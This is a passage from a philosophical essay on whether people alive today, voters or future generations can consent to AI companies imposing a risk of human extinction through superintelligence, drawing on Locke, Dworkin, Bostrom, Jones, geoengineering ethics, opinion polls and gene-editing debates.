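Her first two answers are weak on their own. A user doesn't need to know a chatbot's electricity consumption to consent to using it, any more than a patient needs to know the hospital's. And a journalist who joins X for her career has still agreed to join X, just as a patient can agree to an unpleasant drug because the alternative is worse. Her answer about the larger project is much harder to rebut, and it fits O'Neill's point that people consent to an act under some description. Someone who asks a chatbot for a lasagne recipe has agreed to receive a recipe, which is not the same as agreeing to the larger project.

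In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the philosopher A. John Simmons explained why silence counts as consent when the chair of a meeting asks for objections. Everyone knows the chair has asked, they have time to answer, objecting is easy, and nobody will suffer much for it. By contrast, nobody has asked chatbot users about superintelligence, and there is no moment at which they could object.

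A company could try to fix this by adding a line to its terms of service: "By using this product, you accept a risk of human extinction." Users who read it would at least know what they were being asked to accept. But those who declined would face the same risk as those who clicked "I agree". If a surgeon told a patient he would operate whether or not she signed the form, signing it would hardly count as consent.

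The argument from use has some merit, though. A subscriber who knows that a company may be endangering everyone, and pays it $20 a month anyway, is helping to fund the danger. If she later complains that the company is gambling with her life, it can fairly ask why she kept paying. Her payments may weaken her complaint, but they don't weaken that of a neighbour who has never used a chatbot.

### What a majority can agree to

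A vote avoids many of these problems because voters know they are being asked and can say no. But it is hard to claim the consent of people who vote no and lose.

Locke thought a majority could bind a dissenter because the dissenter had already consented to majority rule. On his account, when people unanimously agree to form one community, each of them agrees to let the majority decide from then on. Requiring unanimity for every decision would be unworkable, because some people are always ill or busy, and people have different opinions. Even if this is a fair description of some countries, it doesn't describe humanity, because nobody has ever agreed to join a world community that makes decisions by majority vote.

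The philosopher Jukka Varelius defends collective informed consent without relying on an earlier agreement of this kind. He is answering the objection, which Hansson also makes, that consent gives each person a veto and is therefore unsuitable for groups. Varelius thinks vetoes are appropriate for some collective decisions. Where they aren't, he would give each person as much power over the decision as her interests in it deserve. To compare those interests, he adapts a scale that two legal theorists devised for comparing the harms done by crimes. He also doesn't think ownership always gives a person a veto. If a woman owns a field that doesn't matter to her, and other people can survive only by using it, he thinks it would be strange to let her refuse.

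Suppose a town of 1,000 people votes on building a dam. The dam would lower electricity bills for the 900 who live uphill, but the 100 who live below it would drown if it burst. In an ordinary vote, the 900 can win. If votes are weighted so that a life counts for 20 times as much as a lower bill, the 100 can win by 2,000 votes to 900. This weighting seems a clear improvement, and Varelius's approach also allows for compensating people whose interests a decision harms.

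Weighted voting helps much less with extinction, because everyone has a life at stake. If each person's vote counts the same, the result is an ordinary majority vote, and the dissenters still lose. If having a life at stake instead gives each person a veto, a single refusal can stop the project. The man with a fatal illness complicates this a little, since he might die without superintelligence, but giving his vote extra weight wouldn't protect the people who vote against him.

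It is also doubtful that a decision of this kind should be called consent. If the members of a tennis club vote to lease out its courts, the club has consented to the lease, even if some members opposed it, because the courts belong to the club. But the members can't vote to lease out somebody's car, however large the majority, unless she has agreed to put it at the club's disposal. So a majority could consent to a risk of death on everyone's behalf only if the members' lives were at the group's disposal in something like the way the tennis courts are.

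Democracies do sometimes treat lives that way when they conscript soldiers, including men who voted against the war. Locke accepted that a sergeant may order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon, though not take a penny of his money, because he thought armies need this kind of obedience to protect everyone else. Conscription may be justified in an emergency, but hardly anyone would tell a conscript who voted against the war that he had consented to it. We would say that his government had the authority to send him. Unless Aaronson is right that AI could save us from something worse, Locke's reason for that authority doesn't easily extend to a gamble with everyone's life, because there is nobody else to protect.

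A vote can therefore confer legitimacy, the authority to decide for people who disagree, even though those people haven't consented. Häggström's phrase "democratically legitimate collective consent" treats legitimacy and consent as the same thing. A fair vote could answer his complaint about private companies transforming society, but not his complaint that Altman is risking Häggström's life without his permission.

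### Geoengineering and the move to legitimacy

People who study geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter climate change, have already had much of this argument. One proposal is to cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere. No country could confine the effects to itself, and people who objected could not opt out.

The Oxford Principles, which Steve Rayner and colleagues proposed as rules for governing geoengineering, say that researchers should wherever possible notify and consult the people their work affects, and "ideally obtain the prior informed consent" of those people. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, traces this requirement to the idea that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Because of the word "ideally", a research team that finds consent impossible to get can consult people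 and carry on, although consultation lets them comment but not refuse.

Wong compares explicit, implied and hypothetical consent as ways of making geoengineering legitimate, and finds serious problems with each. Nobody could get explicit consent from every person affected, many of whom aren't born yet. It is also unclear how anyone could agree voluntarily when they would have to live with the altered climate whatever they said.

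Wong considers a form of implied consent that differs slightly from Locke's. It infers people's agreement from their choices in similar situations. If they already put up with a technology about as risky as geoengineering, we may conclude that they accept geoengineering too. Wong objects that this treats risk as something experts can measure on a single scale, and that it assumes people's values stay the same across settings and decades. It would also let experts decide for everyone else, since they could infer people's consent without asking them.

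The comparison doesn't even favor the AI companies. About 40,000 of some 340 million Americans die on the roads each year, which is roughly a 0.12% chance of death per decade. Hubinger's 10% is about 85 times higher. Comparing AI to mountain climbing doesn't help the companies either, because climbers choose their risk. The engineer Chauncey Starr, who pioneered this kind of comparison, estimated in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they choose them than when others impose them.

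Wong doesn't say which of the three models is best, because he thinks the choice depends on which political order a person believes in. People who call spraying sulphate particles undemocratic because nobody can opt out are assuming that democracy means taking part directly in decisions. Someone who prefers to let elected representatives decide may not accept that assumption.

Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *AGI and Democracy*, write that letting a few companies pursue AGI unilaterally is "self-evidently undemocratic", and they want the public to decide explicitly whether to build it at all. They don't make the assumption that Wong warns about, because they accept that people can govern through representatives. But nobody elected the boards of AI companies. Altman's plan to let much of the world elect people to a governance board would have partly fixed this. According to Truthdig, OpenAI's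 board now consists of Altman, current and former executives, a retired general and a computer scientist.

Elected governments have had years to stop the AI companies and haven't, but that doesn't necessarily mean they have given permission. A defender of the companies could argue that it does, since Simmons's conditions fit a legislature much better than a chatbot user. Its members know what the companies are trying to do and can object by passing a law. However, legislatures fail to act for many reasons, including deadlock. A ban needs a majority, and without one the companies can continue even if few members support them. If 45% of a parliament wants a ban, 15% wants the technology and the rest can't decide, the companies go ahead with the support of 15%.

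Wong reports that David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer argued in 2009 that geoengineering researchers should get informed consent, but had decided by 2013 that the medical idea doesn't suit this kind of work. They now think that a decision on geoengineering is legitimate if the political institutions making it are legitimate, represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights.

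Häggström's position on AI has moved in the same direction, but this version is more careful than his because its condition about rights prevents a majority from voting to do whatever it likes to everyone else. The condition also brings back the question of individual consent, which the move to legitimacy was supposed to avoid. An institution that respects everyone's rights can authorise a serious risk of death by a vote unless each person has a right not to face such a risk without her permission. So anyone who replaces consent with legitimacy still has to say what rights people have against being put in danger.

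Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that others may override people's refusal of solar geoengineering when those people are among the main contributors to the emissions behind the climate crisis. They are answering critics who say that it must not go ahead without the consent of states and their citizens. Their argument is partly right, because a man who sets fire to a building can't complain when firefighters break down his door to reach the fire.

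The argument works better for states than for citizens, though. A child in Texas has had no influence over American emissions, yet she would suffer along with everyone else if geoengineering went badly. The argument also gives AI companies very little help, because they would want to override the refusal of people like the farmer in Malawi, who did nothing to cause the diseases that superintelligence might cure. If anything, it supports the companies' critics. Suppose several countries agreed to inspect one another's data centres to prevent a dangerous AI system, and the country building one refused. On Pacaol and Tumulak's reasoning, its refusal would count for less than anyone else's.

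### Whose vote would it be?

Samuel quotes an old saying, "What touches all should be decided by all." It comes from a Roman law code, where it concerned guardians who shared a ward and all had to approve before their joint guardianship could end. In 1295, Edward I of England quoted it in a summons to Parliament, where a few hundred men would consent on behalf of the whole country. "All" can mean each person separately or everyone taken together, and people who quote the saying about AI don't always notice that they have to choose between these meanings.

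On either meaning, a risk of extinction affects everyone in the world, and no existing electorate comes close to including them all. If every American voted to build superintelligence, about 96% of the people at risk would have had no vote. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that the future of AI "cannot be decided by a few countries" or by a few billionaires, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires*.

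A worldwide referendum would come closer to getting each person's consent. But many people live under governments that don't hold free elections, and they could not safely campaign against something their rulers wanted. About 30% of the world's people are under 18 and would presumably have no vote, although they have the most years to lose.

Voting by country would be easier to organise, but two-thirds of the UN's 193 members could carry a motion with less than a tenth of the world's population between them. Counting people would let a handful of very large countries outvote everyone else. Switzerland has a similar problem with its cantons, and changes its constitution only if a majority of voters and a majority of cantons both agree. A rule like that could work for the world, at least in theory, but somebody would have to choose it. People who expected to lose under it would argue for a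 different one, and no electorate has the authority to settle that dispute, because it is about who belongs to the electorate and how to count its votes.

Refusing superintelligence takes a much smaller electorate than accepting it. A country that bans it within its own borders doesn't need foreigners' consent, because the ban exposes them to no new danger, though some may lose a cure they hoped for. In an LBC article, *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, the campaigner Andrea Miotti says that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced the world's first bill for such a ban on 8 September 2026, and that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced one in the United States. If both passed, companies in other countries could still build a superintelligence and endanger the British and the Americans, so both proposals also aim at an international ban.

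An international ban also raises the problem of who gets a say. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would forbid training AI systems above a certain size. The United States and China would be the first members of the council in charge of it. They could admit other powerful countries later, and as many states as possible would join the treaty itself. Scher and colleagues want few countries to have a say in changing the treaty's terms, so that changes can happen quickly. They expect sanctions to persuade at least some reluctant states to join.

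The two governments represent just over a fifth of the world's people, and one of them doesn't hold competitive national elections. This may be tolerable while the ban lasts, since the council would mostly be protecting everyone else from a danger they never agreed to. The council would still have a great deal of power, and Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian government, though they think the present course creates more. Lifting the ban would be harder to justify, because a council that decided to build superintelligence would be imposing whatever risk remained on billions of people it doesn't represent.

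### What "strong public buy-in" would take

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Hinton and Bengio signed in October 2025, is the best-known attempt to write public agreement into a rule for AI. It had 71,390 signatures by late July 2026. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence that would be lifted only with a scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". The statement doesn't define buy-in or specify whose is required.

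Some of them seem to see the safety condition as the main one. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes Stuart Russell describing the statement as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", which doesn't mention the public. In the same release, Yoshua Bengio says the public needs a much stronger say in decisions that will shape everyone's future. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complains that AI developers haven't asked humanity whether this is OK and adds, "We did", referring to a poll of Americans that the institute had commissioned.

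A favourable poll would be the easiest way to claim buy-in, and probably the worst. Businesses talk about getting buy-in from their staff when they have already made a decision and want people to go along with it. AI companies can afford a very large advertising campaign, and hundreds of millions of people talk to their products. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* makes a related complaint that two recent forecasts of AI's future treat the public either as a population to protect or as an audience to mobilise behind somebody else's plan. The condition would give the public very little protection if a company could satisfy it by persuading enough people to feel good about AI.

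Public consultation by the companies wouldn't be enough either. Lazar and Pascal distinguish democratic inputs from democratic control. A company that invites the public's suggestions still decides which questions to ask and what to do with the answers. Lazar and Pascal expect investors' billions to matter more than those suggestions when the two conflict. They want governments to build up public AI research as an alternative and to maintain oversight of private research.

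Meaningful buy-in would require a binding vote on a specific proposal, held before any company starts building the system. An independent body would have to tell voters the range of expert estimates and the alternatives. The vote would need to include as much of the world as possible, and a bare majority shouldn't be enough, because the losers can't leave. People would also have to be able to change their minds, perhaps through a second vote a few years later, before construction began. No such process exists, but the ban the signatories asked for need not be permanent, because whoever wants to build a superintelligence can work to meet these conditions first.

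Suppose somebody held a worldwide vote and 80% voted yes. If the whole population were divided the same way, 1.6 billion people would be on the losing side. What they were owed would depend mostly on the signatories' other condition. If scientists broadly agreed that the danger of extinction was tiny, the dissenters would be in much the same position as people who voted against a railway. They might hate what it did to their town, but the vote would be a good justification for going ahead despite their objections. It would be a very poor justification if scientists still thought there was a one-in-ten chance that everyone would die.

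## Would people alive today accept the gamble, and would that count as consent?

A defender of the AI companies could also argue that no vote is needed. Everyone alive is going to die, the argument goes, but superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that would otherwise kill us. Anyone who understood this would accept some risk of extinction for her own sake, so the companies are only doing what informed people would want. This appeal to hypothetical consent works only if people really would take the gamble, and if their willingness helps justify the risk even though nobody has asked them.

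### Surgery for a fatal condition

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the most detailed case for taking the gamble. Bostrom rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, which Russell and Yampolskiy have both used, and compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease. Without surgery, she might live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. Surgery could kill her immediately, but if it works, she gains many healthy years. Bostrom says that doing without superintelligence isn't safe either, because 170,000 people die every day.

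He considers only the interests of people who already exist. In his simplest model, they have an average of 40 years left. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

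(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The result doesn't depend entirely on a cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's remaining 40, the limit would still be 33%. A 10% risk would break even if success added about four and a half years.

Most of the paper is about when to launch. A delay gives safety research time to reduce the risk, but people keep dying in the meantime. If the risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of what remains each year, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of about eight months. If people discount future years of life by 3% a year, the best delay grows to about two and a half years. With a starting risk of 10% and the same rate of progress, the best delay is zero with or without discounting.

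In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore suggests moving quickly towards AGI and then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and when he posted the paper online, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nonetheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

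A reader commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that its surgery comparison leaves out the patient's own preferences and lets a social planner decide when to operate. People may want their children to have happy lives, or want to live in a world they understand. This objection seems right against anyone who treats the paper as evidence of consent, which Bostrom doesn't do. He notes that people's preferences can differ from their narrow self-interest, as when an old man would rather wait for the sake of his grandchild. He thinks such concerns may roughly cancel out, because young people also care about their parents and grandparents.

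People may also dislike the gamble even when it improves their life expectancy. Bostrom accepts that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately. One of his models allows for this by making each extra year worth slightly less than the one before. In that model, a person would take the bet if her chance of winning were 60%. Many people would surely want much better odds.

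### One operation for the whole ward

People have an average of 40 years left, but the number varies so much that they would disagree widely about the gamble. Suppose that success would give everyone 100 more years of life, counted from today, and that people care only about how long they can expect to live. A girl with 75 years left breaks even at a 25% chance of death, because a 75% chance of 100 years is worth the same to her as 75 certain years. A man with 8 years left breaks even at 92%. At a 50% risk, the gamble would raise his expected remaining life from 8 years to 50 and cut hers from 75 to 50.

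The table gives the highest risk worth taking on this calculation, for a gain of 100 years and for Bostrom's 1,400:

| Years left without superintelligence | Success gives 100 years | Success gives 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25% | 95% |
| 40 | 60% | 97% |
| 8 | 92% | 99% |

With 1,400 years to win, the girl and the man nearly agree about whether to take the gamble, but they still disagree about when. Suppose that launching now carries a 20% risk and launching in ten years a 2% risk. Even if success gives only 100 years from the launch, the girl can expect 80 years if the company launches now and 108 if it waits, assuming she survives the decade. The man can expect 80 years if it launches now but only 8 if it waits, because he will die before the launch. Raising the prize to 1,400 years makes waiting even better for her but no better for him.

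The comparison with surgery fails here because Bostrom's heart patient can weigh her own illness against her own chances. Launching a superintelligence is more like an operation that a hospital must perform on every patient in the ward at once, including a child with a broken toe. Bostrom agrees that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. He argues that the best launch date is earlier if a policymaker gives extra weight to the worst off. That may be a good reason to listen to a dying patient who wants the operation, but it doesn't mean that the child would agree to it.

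The calculation doesn't predict very well what a given person would accept, either. Häggström is 58, so he probably has about 25 years left and would break even at a risk of around 75% if success gave him 100 years. He thinks the risk is well into double digits, which could still be far below 75%, yet he wants the race stopped. He may be thinking of other people, doubt the promised benefits, or prefer to wait until the risk is lower. An informed person can reasonably refuse for any of these reasons.

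There is also some reason to worry about who decides. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even bigger risks. If that is right, a company whose leaders badly want to live for centuries might launch AGI before it would be in most people's interests.

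### What would people risk for money?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks a similar question about wealth. He supposes that AI could make the economy grow by 10% a year, compared with the 2% Americans have been used to for 150 years, but that each year of running it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone, a figure he admits he made up. He then asks how many years to let it run.

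His answer depends on what people would pay to stay alive. A year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, roughly six times the $40,000 she consumes a year. With 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction, it is worth running the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. People eventually reach that point because, as they get richer, they gain less from more money and have more to lose by dying.

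In Jones's model, how long to run the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists measure with a number called gamma. If gamma is 1, each doubling of income is worth as much as the last, and the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years. People end up 55 times richer if they survive, but the chance of extinction is one in three. If gamma is 2, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction. These results assume an annual risk of 1%, which is a made-up number. If the annual risk is 2% instead, the best choice is never to start the AI, at either value of gamma.

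In a second model, the whole risk comes at once, when people first use the AI. Without AI, incomes grow by 2% a year and people live to 100 on average. Jones calculates the highest risk of extinction worth taking for three possible rewards:

| Gamma | 10% growth | Unlimited income at once | 10% growth and a life expectancy of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
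| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the middle column, even unlimited wealth isn't worth an 8% risk to someone with a gamma of 2, because there is a limit to how much satisfaction money can give her. In Jones's model, an average American already gets six-sevenths of the satisfaction that any amount of money could give her, and ordinary growth will bring her closer to the limit anyway. Longer life has no such limit, and it can be compared directly with the risk because both are measured in chances of being alive.

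So an informed person's answer may depend mostly on whether she believes AI would extend her life. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). If we treat the mean as a risk of extinction, it is far too high for someone with a gamma of 2 to accept if she expects only to get richer, but low enough if she expects to live to 200.

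Jones also points out that poor people have more to gain from faster growth and may be more willing to gamble. A farmer in Malawi might therefore accept a risk that a Californian engineer would refuse, but only if he expected a share of the new wealth, which Jones assumes in his model.

Jones works out what a planner should do to maximise total welfare, including that of people born later, rather than predicting how anyone would vote. His planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people see these as different, and that accounting for this could lower the limits on the risk.

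### Aaronson's 2%, and why risks add up

A simpler way to ask the question is to have each person name her Faust parameter, the highest risk she would accept. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson defines his as the chance of existential catastrophe he would accept "in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions", and says that it "might be as high as" 2%. He separately estimates the actual danger, putting the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction at about 2%, and the chance that it plays a central part in saving humanity at least as high.

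His parameter therefore measures the risk of death someone would accept in exchange for knowledge. Someone with no interest in dark matter might not accept even a 0.1% risk to learn what it is, but might accept 10% for a cure for her child's cancer. To predict whether she would accept, we would have to know what she was being offered as well as how likely she was to die.

We would also have to know how many times she would be asked. If each release has a 2% risk, the chance of surviving Häggström's 35 releases is 0.98<sup>35</sup>, or 49.3%. Someone who would accept a total risk of at most 2% could accept 35 equally risky releases only if each had a risk of about 1 in 1,700 or less.

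This calculation assumes that the risks are independent, like repeated rolls of a die, but they might not be. Suppose there is a 2% chance that AI systems of a certain kind are deadly, in which case the first one released will kill everyone. If we survive the first, the other 34 are safe, so the total risk is still only 2%. The true total is probably between 2% and the figure for independent risks, since new models resemble old ones but are also more capable. Either way, a company relying on people's Faust parameters would have to apply them to its whole programme.

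### What people say when someone asks

Recent polls suggest that many people would refuse the gamble, at least for now. On 13–15 September 2026, Public First polled more than 2,000 people each in the United Kingdom, Germany, Spain, Canada, the United States and France for Politico. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian report on the results, 45% to 51% in each country agreed that AI was already advanced enough and that further development should pause. Between 31% and 40% wanted work on more powerful models to continue because of the benefits they expected. On average, 12% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

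Polls in the United States give similar results, with some variation depending on the question:

- More than half of voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI, according to Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*.
- In an AP-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow.
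- A YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, which is the basis for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development, but that very few wanted to stop it completely.
- In an earlier poll, 30% of Americans said that superhuman AI should never be developed, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

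Poll answers depend a good deal on the options offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a poll of 1,007 likely voters, conducted on 10–11 June with a margin of error of 4.2 points. The poll paired policies against each other and presented each one with the strongest objection to it. The institute reports that mandatory safety standards beat every alternative, including a ban and no regulation. But a voter who chooses standards over a ban hasn't agreed to a risk of extinction, since she may well expect the standards to remove it.

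None of these figures measures how large a risk people would accept. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll comes closest, but it measured what people expect to happen. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% of Americans see a high risk of human extinction from AI. Someone who sees a high risk might still be more willing to take it than someone who sees a low one. Researchers could learn more by describing a specific benefit, such as 100 healthy years, and asking each person for the highest chance of death she would accept to get it. They could also ask whether she would rather wait ten years for better odds.

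The same poll found that 57% of Americans think AI is bad for society, while 50% think it is good for them personally. So we can't assume that people who would gain from AI also approve of it. Young people are more worried than old people in both this poll and the AP-NORC poll. The break-even calculation would predict this, since young people have more years to lose, but they may be worried about jobs instead.

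A defender of the companies can fairly reply that these people aren't well informed. Few of them have read Bostrom, and some might change their minds if they understood how much they stood to gain. Others might turn against AI if they learned what Hubinger thinks of the risk. We don't know which group is larger. A company could find out by explaining both sides to people and asking them again, and if it did this properly, it would be close to seeking actual consent.

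### Does imagined agreement count?

Even if we knew that nearly everyone alive would accept the gamble if they understood it, the companies would still need a reason to think this gave them permission.

In a 1973 essay on John Rawls's theory of justice, Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". He imagines owning a painting that he would have sold for $100 on Monday because he didn't know its value. On Tuesday he learns that it is worth much more. A buyer can't insist on having it for $100 on Wednesday just because Dworkin would have agreed on Monday. We can also change the example so that Dworkin knows all the facts, as the people in the defender's argument do. Suppose he knows that the painting is worth $10,000 and would gladly accept $12,000. The buyer still can't take it while he is out and leave the money.

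Dworkin thought hypothetical agreements could be useful. If a rule is so sensible that everyone would have accepted it beforehand, this draws our attention to the reasons in its favour, and those reasons may justify it. But then the reasons justify the rule and the agreement adds nothing, as Coleman objected to Posner. If we expect people to accept superintelligence only because it would raise their life expectancy, we may as well argue directly that raising life expectancy justifies the risk. That argument from benefits might succeed, but it doesn't rely on consent.

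Another approach asks what people ought to agree to. The philosopher David Estlund calls this normative consent. In his example, a plane has crashed, and a flight attendant tells an uninjured passenger to help the wounded. Refusing would be wrong, so Estlund thinks the passenger has a duty to follow her instructions even if he refuses. In *Normative consent is not consent*, Manson (2013) denies that this is a kind of consent. The passenger may well have a duty to help, but Manson seems right that he hasn't consented, because consent gives a person control over what others may do to her, and she has no control if "no" has the same effect as "yes".

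Normative consent would be of limited use to the AI companies, because they would first have to show that refusing is wrong. They might say that a healthy woman who refuses is condemning sick people to death. But as the symmetry objection showed, people are usually allowed to protect themselves from a rescue that has a substantial chance of killing them. Refusing might be wrong if the risk were one in a billion, but then the companies could defend themselves by pointing to the small risk instead.

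David Enoch gives the best defence of hypothetical consent in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017). He distinguishes two values within autonomy, sovereignty, which means having the final say over one's own life, and non-alienation, which means living in a way that fits one's deepest commitments. Hypothetical consent can't give a person sovereignty, because she hasn't decided anything, but Enoch thinks it can matter for non-alienation.

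An unconscious patient shows why this is plausible. If her doctors learn that she is a devout Jehovah's Witness, they have a strong reason not to give her blood. They can't give her the final say, but they can avoid saving her in a way she would find abhorrent.

Enoch's distinction slightly helps the AI companies' case. Suppose a dying man would gladly take a 10% risk for a chance at a cure. If a company imposed that risk without asking him, it would be ignoring his right to decide, but it wouldn't be acting against his values. He would therefore have a weaker complaint than a woman who would have refused. Her complaint would be just as strong no matter how many other people would have accepted the risk.

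His complaint would remain, too. Doctors guess what an unconscious patient would want because they can't ask her. A similar excuse might apply to people not yet born, but most living adults can answer for themselves. Suppose a company had an AI system that could predict, with 99% accuracy, what each living person would say if fully informed. The company could use the predictions to decide whether it was worth asking people, but not as a substitute for asking them. Even a surgeon who knows his patient well can't start operating while she is still reading the consent form. The system would also be wrong about 80 million of the 8 billion people alive.

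## Can people not yet born consent, or can anyone consent for them?

Nobody can ask people who haven't been born whether they accept a risk. Philosophers have argued most about what follows from this when discussing heritable gene editing, which changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that the resulting child can pass on. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Their parents had signed a consent form, but neither the twins nor any descendants who may inherit the edits could consent.

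### Editing someone who cannot answer

The simplest objection extends the medical rule to descendants, who have not consented to a change in their genes. This would forbid far too much. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, reports two replies from the philosopher Søren Holm. First, people already make decisions with large effects on their descendants, such as which country to live in, and hardly anyone thinks they need the descendants' permission. Second, if missing consent were the problem, it would count equally against edits that help. Parents couldn't use editing to spare a child Tay-Sachs, a genetic disease that usually kills in early childhood, because the child hadn't consented.

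The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas is more careful. In *The Debate on the Ethical Self-Understanding of the Species* (2003), he lets a doctor assume a future child's consent only to prevent evils that are "unquestionably extreme and likely to be rejected by all". A doctor who prevents Tay-Sachs can think of the embryo as a patient who will one day be able to answer the doctor. Parents who choose mathematical talent for their child can't assume her agreement in the same way, because she may want to be a musician.

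Parents also push children towards mathematics with lessons and praise, and few people think this needs the child's consent. Habermas answers that a teenager can dispute her parents' expectations, whereas a genetic edit is a one-sided decision about her life that she can't reverse. When she learns of it, she may feel that she shares the authorship of her life with her parents. He accepts that the same criticism applies to some upbringing, such as drilling a small child to become a tennis champion. He doesn't object to the technology itself, and his argument wouldn't apply if the girl could painlessly undo the edit or had chosen it for herself as an adult.

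He doesn't make an exception for traits that nearly everyone would like. A person with a brilliant memory may have things she needs to forget, and a very intelligent child may attract envy or become ceaselessly ambitious. Parents can't know how a trait will affect a particular child's life, so he thinks they can't claim the child's agreement to it.

The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Thomas McCarthy asked Habermas why it should matter to a person whether her genes came from chance or a designer, since she didn't choose them either way. Habermas replies that she can call a designer to account. That is true, but it doesn't show that she is less free, since she can leave an unwanted gift for mathematics unused wherever it came from. Habermas also admits that people might get used to learning that somebody had designed their genes, and say "so what?" McConnell (2010), in *Genetic intervention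 and the parent-child relationship*, argues that objections like Habermas's resonate with many people but fail.

*In Defense of Prenatal Genetic Interventions* uses a veil of ignorance as another way to get consent in advance. In this thought experiment, people choose rules without knowing who they will turn out to be. This may be a good way to find out whether a rule is fair to children. But nobody has actually agreed to anything, so it has the same weakness as Dworkin's hypothetical contract.

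Habermas's prediction about how genetically edited children would feel is probably the weakest part of his case, but his rule about which goals justify acting without consent doesn't depend on it. An irreversible decision is much easier to justify to the person who has to live with it if it saved her from something terrible than if it gave her something her parents happened to want.

### Gunderson's reply

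Gunderson thinks that talk of future people's consent is confused, and he examines each kind of consent in turn, starting with consent given now. Someone who doesn't exist can't agree to anything, and he thinks it is equally incoherent to say that she currently fails to agree. "Incoherent" seems too strong, since the people who will be born in 2150 have not agreed to anything yet. But he is right that this isn't a refusal, because unlike a patient who won't sign a form, they aren't withholding something they could give.

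Future people might approve of the risk once they are old enough, but philosophers disagree about whether later approval counts as consent. Some, including Rosemary Carter and Gerald Dworkin, have used subsequent consent to defend paternalism, which means overriding a person's choices for her own good. Gunderson sides with their critics. Consent gives permission, so it has to come before the act. If a thief takes a woman's property and she later approves, he still stole it, and her approval is closer to forgiveness. A right would also give people very little protection if anyone could violate it first and seek their approval afterward.

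Gunderson adds that we can't predict what people several generations from now will approve of, because we don't know what technologies they will have or how today's moral arguments will turn out. Later approval of a gamble with extinction has an even worse defect, because only survivors could give it. If a company took a 50% risk of extinction and humanity survived, everyone might thank it, but nobody would be left to object if humanity died out.

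Hypothetical consent works best when we know something about the person's values. Doctors can presume that an unconscious stranger wants to live, because most people in their society do, and they can judge her wishes better if her husband tells them what she cares about. Gunderson thinks neither method works for future people. We can't say what they would consent to now, because they have no values now, and if we ask what they will consent to later, we are relying on subsequent consent again.

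The bioethicist Fritz Allhoff suggests that we can at least presume consent to goods that are worth having whatever else a person wants, such as intelligence. Gunderson replies that for any such good we can imagine somebody who would reject it. But this standard is too strict, because we can also imagine an unconscious stranger who would reject life-saving treatment, and Gunderson accepts that doctors may usually presume consent in such cases. We can't tell whether the people of 2150 will want better memories, but we know that hardly any of them will want to die of Tay-Sachs at age four, or to die because of a machine that somebody built before they were born.

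That leaves proxy consent, a term Gunderson uses for cases where the proxy works out what the patient would have wanted. A husband can do this for his unconscious wife, but nobody can do it for a person who has never had any wishes. For such a person, a proxy can only do what seems best, which is called the best-interests standard. Gunderson says that a decision made by this standard no longer involves the patient's own consent.

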